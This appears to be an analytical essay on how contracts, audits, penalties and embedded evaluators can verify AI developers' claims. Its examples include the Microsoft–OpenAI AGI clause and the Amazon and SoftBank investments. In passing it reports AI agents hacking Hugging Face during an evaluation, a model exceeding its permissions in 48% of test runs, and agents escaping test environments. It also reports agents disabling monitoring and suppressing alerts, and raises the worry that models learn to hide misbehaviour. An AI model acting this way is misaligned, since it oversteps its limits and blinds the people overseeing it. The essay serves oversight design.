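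OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A company paid according to that figure could raise it by letting agents run longer.

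A contract might turn the goal into a usable milestone by requiring the system to complete 80% of a sample of three-day tasks with at most one human intervention in each. Someone outside the company would have to draw the sample. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be harder to specify. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which leaves open how much less.

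A developer could promise a number instead, such as the share of its research projects that its own AI systems lead. The contract would still have to define leading a project and name who decides. Tying payment to a share is also risky, because the developer can change the total number of projects. If every project counted equally and AI systems led 25 out of 100, the developer could raise the share to 50% by adding 50 small projects for them to lead, without speeding up any of the original research.

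Outsiders can't simply replace such figures with public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. This seems right, but inside evidence can be poor too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier risk report by Anthropic, says it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

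### Safety has no completion date

Unlike a capability milestone, safety has no completion date, because the funder is waiting for something not to happen. The soft-deadline contract gets honest reports about the pattern because the funder pays the company only for a finished tool that everyone can see. A funder who tried to pay for safety itself would have no visible event like that to pay for.

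She could pay for each year without an incident, but quiet years are weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe one would cause a visible incident once every ten years on average. After one quiet year, she should raise her probability that the model is safe from 50% to 52.5%. Reaching 95% would take about 29 quiet years, and the company will have replaced the model long before then. The payment would also give the company a reason to hide incidents or avoid looking for them.

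Tests for bad behaviour produce results sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test. Even if an outsider ran it, a hundred runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%.

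A fall in detected misbehaviour can be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show far fewer such problems, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. A funder who pays for fewer detected problems could therefore reward a company for training its model to hide them.

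### What a funder can pay for instead

She can pay for a method that the company hands over, as she did in the original example. An outside laboratory could prepare forty models, train half of them to deceive users, and not tell the company which. If the contract required the tool to classify at least 36 correctly, random guessing would almost never pass. The parties would then have the visible, dated final success that the soft deadline requires. The remaining weakness is that planted deception may be easier to find than deception that a model has learned by itself.

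Replication fits the first step better, because others can reproduce a finding even if it is not yet a tool. If an outside team gets the same result from the company's code and data, the private pattern becomes a verifiable milestone. Simple replication is also getting easier. Anthropic reports that on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI models can rerun published research, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But a rerun shows only that the code produces the reported result, so the contract should also require the pattern to appear in a model that the company did not choose.

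A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular model could ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The milestone would be met on the date the reviewer accepts the case, though acceptance depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement and independence. Acceptance is a better condition for permission than for payment, because a regulator can withdraw permission if new evidence undermines the argument, whereas a funder may be unable to recover a bonus the company has already spent.

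For the detector, the funder could use a replicated pattern as the first milestone and the delivered tool as the second. She could also hold back part of the reward until the tool passes a similar test on models released a year later. The company can't tune the tool to models that don't yet exist, so the delayed payment gives it a reason to do some of the work that the first test wouldn't detect.

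## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause and other milestone payments

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license its technology to Microsoft, but only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two companies kept such a clause in their contracts until April 2026. During that time they changed the definition of AGI, the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, and how much depended on the answer.

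### AGI on OpenAI's word

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, in which the company offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power. If the company reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words.

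Two honest people could disagree about whether a system met this definition. Suppose a system outperformed people in jobs that accounted for 60% of all wages but only 40% of all workers. OpenAI could argue that these jobs made up most economically valuable work, and Microsoft could argue that they didn't.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* attributes that power to OpenAI's board. After declaring AGI, OpenAI could keep its most valuable technology or sell it to someone else. The clause therefore gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI too early, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would.

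Microsoft could presumably have challenged a declaration in court, but the vague definition of AGI would have made the result hard to predict. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power was a more practical protection. While it lasted, a declaration that ended the partnership would have hurt OpenAI too. A company in that position might even delay declaring AGI after achieving it.

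### One hundred billion dollars of profit

The companies later defined AGI in terms of profits. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, reported by The Information in December 2024 and quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Evidence from the Musk trial suggests how large those entitlements were. California Insider describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion. The target would rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four of those 20% increases would raise it to $191 billion even without inflation. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' entitlements, as the reported wording suggests, it would have risen each year too.

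This definition protected Microsoft better than the first one, since OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. Accountants can audit profits, but the reported test was the ability to generate them, which OpenAI might have tried to prove with a forecast. OpenAI still made the declaration and gained from it, so it now had an incentive to exaggerate its future profits. Microsoft could have contested the forecast, but neither side could have proved it right or wrong at the time.

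The profit test also made the milestone a poor measure of the technology it was supposed to describe. A system that outperformed people at most jobs might fail the test if competitors with similar systems drove prices down, while a system that did only a few jobs might pass if it did them profitably for a billion customers. A regulator who relied on this clause for a warning about dangerous capabilities would have learned mainly about OpenAI's business.

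### A panel that could reject a claim

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It also reduced the consequences of a declaration.

| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of the interface through which other companies use its models | On AGI |
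| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period than before |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Rights to models and products, including those developed after AGI | After 2032 |

OpenAI still gained from a declaration of AGI, but less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to later models. Microsoft's loss was also smaller because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. If a declaration saved OpenAI $6 billion in revenue-share payments, Microsoft would lose that income, but its stake would gain about $1.6 billion in value, leaving a net loss of about $4.4 billion.

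The panel reduced OpenAI's incentive to overclaim but did not remove it. Suppose the panel would approve one false declaration in ten. With $6 billion to gain, OpenAI would profit on average from a false declaration unless a rejection cost it more than $670 million. The published terms set no penalty for a rejected declaration, so the harm to OpenAI would have been mostly to its reputation and its relationship with Microsoft.

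The panel also could do little about concealment. It would verify a declaration that OpenAI had made, and the published terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process. If OpenAI had reached AGI and said nothing, perhaps to avoid regulation, Microsoft would have kept its rights and had no reason to object, though the public might have.

The agreement might also have encouraged OpenAI to keep its best systems out of public view. OpenAI counted models intended only for internal use as part of its research methods. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have kept a powerful new model from Microsoft by using it only inside the company. If OpenAI had released the model, Microsoft would have had rights to it through 2032.

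We can't judge how well the panel would have worked. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not name its members, publish its criteria or explain what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they did not agree on a definition or a timeline. The Decoder also points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier.

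On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and other investors. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could still declare AGI and gain from it, the panel could still reject the declaration, and OpenAI still had more to gain from falsely claiming AGI than from concealing it. The statement reassured anyone who feared that the new deals had changed Microsoft's rights. But the companies had not published the definition they were using in October, so outsiders still didn't know whether it was the 2019 definition, the profit test or something else.

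### Payments that no longer depend on AGI

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that removed the clause. The amendment requires OpenAI to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

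Willison concludes from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in force. Quartz agrees, reading the wording to mean that Microsoft can now work out what each side owes without first assessing whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

In their joint announcement, the companies gave commercial reasons for the change. They said the partnership had to keep evolving because of the rapid pace of innovation, and that they wanted to simplify it. They argued that greater predictability would help them build computing infrastructure together while leaving each free to pursue new opportunities. They did not say that AGI had proved too hard to define or verify.

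The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud prompted the negotiations, because Microsoft thought the plan might breach its contract. Quartz adds that Microsoft had reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI, and that OpenAI's head of revenue had complained in an internal memo that the old terms made it harder to reach business customers. This dispute over cloud services could explain the renegotiation even if nobody was worried about a false declaration of AGI.

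OpenAI can no longer reduce its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, so Microsoft has no such declaration to contest. But OpenAI does have an incentive to delay revenue. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source. If the total paid is still below the cap in late 2030, OpenAI would save $200 million by moving $1 billion of revenue into 2031. If it will reach the cap anyway, moving revenue only changes when it pays. Accountants know how to look for this kind of manipulation, and a court can compare invoices and dates far more easily than it can decide whether a model outperforms humans at most work.

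### SoftBank's restructuring condition

Other investors have used conditions that are much easier to check. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from co-investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion was due in April. A second payment in December would be up to $30 billion if, by the end of the year, OpenAI had changed how it divided profits among investors, and $10 billion if it hadn't. The deadline could move to early 2026 in certain circumstances.

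So as much as $20 billion depended on a corporate restructuring. OpenAI announced in October that the restructuring was complete, in the same statement that introduced the AGI panel. SoftBank paid its share of the second instalment on 26 December, and its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts the final total at $41 billion, including $11 billion from co-investors.

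Both sides could see whether OpenAI had restructured, and either could have proved it in court. The condition was meant to secure the kind of shares SoftBank wanted, since its investment would become convertible into preferred shares in the new company if OpenAI restructured. It gave SoftBank no evidence about OpenAI's research.

A verifiable condition can also give outsiders bargaining power, because a company that will lose $20 billion if it misses a deadline has to worry about anyone who might delay it. Microsoft announced its support for the restructuring in the same agreement that extended its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The published documents don't show how far SoftBank's deadline influenced those terms.

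SoftBank's next investment, agreed in February 2026, had simpler terms. It invested another $30 billion in three instalments of $10 billion, and SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only customary closing conditions. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) gives calendar dates for the second and third instalments, which a stock-market listing could have brought forward. According to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*, SoftBank made the last payment on 1 October. The funder in Green and Taylor's contract also pays for a while without asking about progress, but she asks at the soft deadline, and SoftBank's published terms include no such question.

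### Amazon's secret milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included a technical milestone. The companies were still negotiating when Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI achieved an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. They signed shortly afterward.

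The signed terms are partly public. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, confirms that the company had to invest the $35 billion if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever happened first. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028. The contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon removed the definition from the public copy. A note at the top describes the omitted information as confidential and "not material", even though the milestone could trigger a $35 billion payment.

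Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire inferred from this that the milestone was not AGI, but a deal can pay out when OpenAI reaches AGI without stopping there. Later reports describe the milestone differently. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times, refers to the launch of an innovative product.

If the milestone in Amazon's contract was AGI, declaring it between the end of February and the end of April 2026 could have brought OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and ended Microsoft's exclusivity and revenue share. Microsoft's contract provided for a panel to check the claim. Under Amazon's contract, OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares. The public copy mentions no panel, so unless the redacted passages provide for one, Amazon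 would have had to challenge a doubtful claim in the Delaware courts.

Amazon's obligation also depended on a condition concerning a "Specified Event", which Amazon redacted as well. OpenAI had to make its best efforts to report any such event within two business days of its senior managers learning about it. If one occurred before a listing and was still unresolved a year later, Amazon's obligation would end, so OpenAI had a reason not to report such events. But OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify before each purchase that the company had kept its side of the agreement, and the contract's limit on damages did not protect a party that committed intentional fraud.

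### When a milestone matters to an investor

Amazon's $35 billion was payment for OpenAI shares at a fixed price of about $688 each, rather than a prize. Amazon could buy the shares at any time, without waiting for the milestone. The amount also did not depend on when OpenAI succeeded, unlike the time-based bonuses in the models.

If the shares had doubled in value, Amazon could have bought $70 billion worth for $35 billion, so it would have wanted to invest with or without a milestone. If they had halved in value, a met milestone would have obliged Amazon to pay $35 billion for shares worth $17.5 billion. Amazon would then have looked hard for reasons to deny that OpenAI had met the milestone, and OpenAI, which might have been short of money, would have been eager to claim that it had. The milestone therefore mattered most when the two sides were most likely to disagree about whether it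 had been met.

In the end, they didn't need to agree. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the remaining money in the second quarter of 2026 and the other $21.3 billion by the end of July. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and according to the Financial Times, neither condition had been met. Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

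Amazon could have waited to invest, since the price was fixed until the end of 2028 and it would have learned more about what the shares were worth. Its reason for not waiting may have been commercial. According to Financial Times sources cited in Zhang's *500亿美元投资都完成*, Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April, which cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the most important condition for the $35 billion was an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which may not have been among the written triggers.

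| Deal | Trigger | Who decides | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 terms | AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20% | The companies removed the trigger in April 2026 |
| SoftBank, March 2025 | Restructuring by the end of the year | Both sides can see it and prove it | Up to $20 billion of a $30 billion instalment | OpenAI restructured and SoftBank paid in December 2025 |
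| SoftBank, February 2026 | Calendar dates, or sooner if OpenAI listed its shares | Nobody needs to | $30 billion | SoftBank had paid in full by 1 October 2026 |
| Amazon, February 2026 | A secret milestone | OpenAI gives notice and a court settles disputes | $35 billion | Reportedly not met, but Amazon paid by the end of July 2026 |
| Amazon, February 2026 | A US listing | OpenAI gives notice and files publicly | The same $35 billion | OpenAI had not listed, but Amazon paid |

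### Have corporate events replaced technical milestones?

The parties to OpenAI's published deals have largely avoided making large payments depend on technical achievements. The AGI clause was the one large payment term that openly did so, and Microsoft and OpenAI replaced it with dates and a cap. SoftBank tied its payments first to OpenAI's restructuring and then to set dates. Amazon's milestone may have been technical, but Amazon ended up paying without it.

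This is a small sample from a single developer, and it leaves out whatever the companies kept secret. GeekWire lists several other terms that Amazon redacted, including what would count as a material breach. The investment would also lapse if a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement between the companies ended. Microsoft and OpenAI haven't published the size of the cap on revenue sharing. Their October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", and allowed OpenAI to release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. The announcement didn't define either of these technical conditions.

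Corporate events aren't completely safe from manipulation either. Once OpenAI notified Amazon that it planned a listing, Amazon had to buy shares four weeks later or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, whichever was later. Both dates could fall before the shares started trading. OpenAI had to believe in good faith that a listing was reasonably likely, but that is a judgement about its own plans, and it might later have changed its mind. It would still have had to publish its accounts first, which would have been a deterrent to using a planned listing just to get Amazon's money early.

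A listing gives investors information about revenue and costs, but it is a poor substitute for a safety milestone because a company can go public while knowing very little about whether its models deceive people. None of the triggers that SoftBank and Amazon disclosed depends on the safety of OpenAI's models.

Governments can sometimes avoid the problem by buying a finished service. The October 2025 agreement lets OpenAI give US national security customers access to its models through any cloud provider. An agency that pays for access can see for itself whether the model is useful, and stop paying if it isn't, without knowing what else OpenAI has built. But if the agency pays OpenAI to develop a new safeguard, or asks for early warning of a dangerous capability, it must again rely on what the company reports.

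Funders of safety research have no stock market listing or corporate restructuring to use as a payment milestone. Those that rely on annual progress reports, as the ALS Association and the US National Institutes of Health do for medical research, judge progress themselves. They can therefore continue a grant because of encouraging results that no court could assess, but they often have only the grantee's account of those results.

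A grant for the deception detector could instead use the two milestones suggested earlier, a replicated pattern and a tested tool. A funder offering $3 million over three years could pay $1 million at the start and another $1 million at each milestone. She should choose the outside team and the testing laboratory herself, because the company would gain $1 million each time they approved its work.

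## Audits, embedded evaluators and penalties

An outside laboratory's test can help a funder who learns nothing from the company's own reports, even though the laboratory will sometimes be wrong. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, studies an expert who knows more than his employer about how much work a project needs and who always prefers to stay employed longer. If his report decided only how long he stayed, he would give whichever report kept him longest. Madsen finds that the best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. The payments can shrink because the expert gives up less by finishing late, as in Green and Taylor's one-breakthrough project.

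If the employer also learns something from the project's output, the best deadline starts out hard and becomes softer as performance declines. "Soft" here means that the deadline responds to output, whereas Green and Taylor's soft deadline leads to random cancellation.

A simpler case shows why output helps. Suppose another year of funding is worth $500 million to the company whether or not it has found the pattern, and the funder wants to keep only a company that has it. She could offer money to leave, but a company with the pattern and a company without it would accept the same offers. In Green and Taylor's contract, the reward for a finished tool separates the two, but here there is no such reward.

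Now she adds a test that a company with the pattern passes 80% of the time and a company without it passes 30% of the time. A company that asks for the extra year gets it only if it passes. Asking is then worth $400 million to a company with the pattern and $150 million to one without it, so if she offers $200 million to leave, the first will ask for the year and the second will take the money. Although the test is often wrong and one in five companies with the pattern loses its funding, she can base the contract on the result because it is verifiable, unlike the pattern.

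### How likely detection has to be

In that example, a company that fails the test loses only the extra funding. A contract or a law can also impose a penalty. Suppose a false claim about safety gains the company B. With probability p somebody catches the lie, and the company then forfeits B and pays a penalty F. On average the lie brings it

(1 − p)B − pF,

so honesty is at least as good if

p ≥ B/(B + F).

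If B is $2 billion, the required chance of detection depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty on top of losing the gain | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $0.5 billion | 80% |
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $8 billion | 20% |

The first row describes a check with no penalty for failing it, as with the published terms of the AGI panel.

An audit doesn't always catch a lie. If auditors recognise a false claim only 60% of the time, a penalty of $0.5 billion isn't enough to deter lying, even if they audit every claim. It would have to be at least $1.33 billion. With a penalty of $8 billion, they would need to audit one claim in three.

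The condition also assumes that the company can both return its gain and pay the penalty. If it has already spent the $2 billion and the funder can collect only F, pF must be at least B. The required chance of detection then rises from 20% to 25% when F is $8 billion, and even certain detection is not enough when F is $0.5 billion.

### What false alarms cost

Auditors also reject some true claims. Let q be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit catches a false claim, and a the chance that it wrongly rejects a true one. The funder needs qd(B + F) to be at least B. If she audits no more than she has to, an honest company's average loss from false alarms is

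qa(B + F) = (a/d)B.

If audits catch every lie but wrongly reject 5% of true claims, honest companies lose $100 million on average, whether the penalty is $0.5 billion or $8 billion. A larger penalty does more harm when an audit wrongly rejects a true claim, but it also lets the funder audit less often, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The larger penalty concentrates the harm on fewer honest companies. One in 100 loses $10 billion, which could bankrupt it, whereas one in 25 loses $2.5 billion under the smaller penalty. A company that dislikes risk would rather face frequent audits and moderate penalties, but the funder saves money on auditors with rare audits and large penalties. Either way, false alarms reduce what a company can expect to earn from real progress, so some honest companies won't attempt the research.

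If the penalties work perfectly, no company lies, so every company that fails an audit is honest. The funder still has to punish those companies, because others would start to lie if she didn't. A second audit reduces the harm to honest companies. If the two teams' mistakes are independent, only one true claim in 400 fails both audits, and the average loss falls from $100 million to $5 million. The second audit adds little if both teams use the same flawed test.

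### Which claims to audit, and when

Audits are expensive. Economists call the problem of deciding when to pay for them costly state verification. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, only a borrower sees what his project earns, but the lender can pay to find out. If she has to decide in advance exactly which reports she will check, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and she checks only if he says he can't pay it. She doesn't need to check a borrower who pays in full, because he gains nothing by pretending to have earned that much. Townsend also showed that checking at random can be cheaper.

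Our funder should therefore audit a company only when it gives the answer that benefits it. If she pays for finding the pattern, that answer is "yes". If an audit costs $50 million, checking a fifth of the "yes" answers costs her an average of $10 million per "yes".

Policing concealment costs more than policing overclaiming. A regulator who restricts dangerous models has to check the answer "no", and a company with nothing to report gives that answer every time. If it reports monthly, checking a fifth of its reports takes 2.4 audits a year and costs $120 million. Each audit is also harder than checking a "yes", where the auditor can start with the evidence the company offers, because the auditor has to search the company for something that may not be there.

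The timing of an inspection matters most when the company can hide the evidence beforehand. Suppose a company gains $500 million a year by secretly using a model it should have reported. The penalty is $1 billion, and an inspector would notice the model if he visited while it was in use. Random visits averaging one every two years deter the company, because at every moment the expected penalty is as large as the gain. If the inspector instead comes every two years on a published date, the company can use the model until the day before and then switch it off.

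Announcing inspection dates in advance does less harm if the company keeps records it can't alter, because the inspector can then check any past day. Announced dates also suit tests that take weeks to prepare.

### A lower price for confession

A regulator can reduce the number of inspections by fining companies less if they report themselves, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test environment, the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, and the fine is $1 billion. Staying silent would cost the company $200 million on average, so it will report the escape if the fine for doing so is slightly lower, say $199 million.

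The company expects to lose almost as much as before, so it has almost as much reason to prevent escapes. But the regulator now hears about every escape and can use her investigators to look for companies that haven't confessed.

The discount has to be larger if confession has other costs. Suppose that once an escape becomes known, lawsuits will cost the company another $150 million. If the company stays silent, it faces the lawsuits only if the regulator finds out, so silence costs it $230 million on average. Confession makes the lawsuits certain, so the regulator must keep the fine for confessing to $80 million or less, or silence will be cheaper.

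California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, shows how such costs can arise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

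OpenAI may not have made its statement about the 80 incidents voluntarily, since Bonta's office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. Still, another developer could reasonably conclude that a candid account of its failures will reappear in a complaint. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the other labs have disclosed less, the case for a discount is stronger.

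Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would be overclaiming. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. In the audit condition, giving up the profits corresponds to forfeiting B, and the penalty corresponds to F. Eighty violations would add only $200,000 for each defendant, and the state would need to prove 200,000 violations to reach $0.5 billion. It might reach that number if the court counted each misled user as a separate violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

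### What the laws check

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first American law regulating frontier AI developers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely mainly on reports that developers write themselves. The European Union's AI Act also gives officials the power to examine a model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
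|---|---|---|---|
| What the largest developers must report | Their safety framework, an account of each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Their safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | Their evaluations and safeguards, and serious incidents without undue delay |
| Who oversees them | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General enforces the law | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
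| Access to the model | No routine access | No routine access | The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also covers concealment inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developer writes the summary, and the law requires it only to describe how it uses outside assessors, not to undergo an outside audit.

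The American fines are very small compared with what a developer might gain by lying. If a lie is worth $2 billion, and a developer who is caught loses that gain and pays a $1 million fine, the chance of detection has to be at least 99.95% to deter the lie. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, a European fine could reach $1.2 billion, which would lower the required chance of detection to 62.5%. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, which may cost the company more than the fine.

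Small fines can still deter a developer that mainly fears the publicity. They also back SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a false report an offence even if it conceals nothing illegal. To enforce the ban, someone in government must be able to recognise a false report, and Jenner & Block note that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

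Employees may recognise a lie sooner than auditors. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report those risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Suppose audits have a 20% chance of catching a lie that would gain the developer $2 billion. With audits alone, deterring the lie takes a penalty of $8 billion. If ten employees also know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the overall chance of detection rises to 52% and the penalty needed falls to $1.8 billion. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 1%, the penalty needed is $5.2 billion. Protecting whistleblowers is much cheaper than raising the penalty by several billion dollars.

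### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

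The AI Responsibility Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing".

This could raise the chance of detection, but the board decides the penalty for failing an audit. The accord might have some indirect legal force. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and then misled people about the result could face the kind of claim that Bonta has brought against OpenAI, depending on state law and what the company had said.

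### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. For instance, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can miss what happens during training or while the company uses a model internally. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would embed them too.

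Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access to its internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

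METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. A middle group of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

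METR has shown that it will publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Evaluators with inside access should find such omissions easier to judge.

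Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues, however, that the six researchers will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the volume of documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

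To put rough numbers on his objection, suppose six people can examine a fifth of the relevant records and would recognise any lie they came across. The chance of detection is then 20%, and deterring a lie worth $2 billion would take a penalty of $8 billion. The only penalty in the announced arrangement is bad publicity. The researchers do have one advantage, because Anthropic can't be sure in advance which fifth they will read.

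### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord.

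Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. They will ask whether training encouraged this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions.

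The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' controls |
| Access to information | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Relevant material on agreed models and periods |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Authorised employees, whom OpenAI selects |
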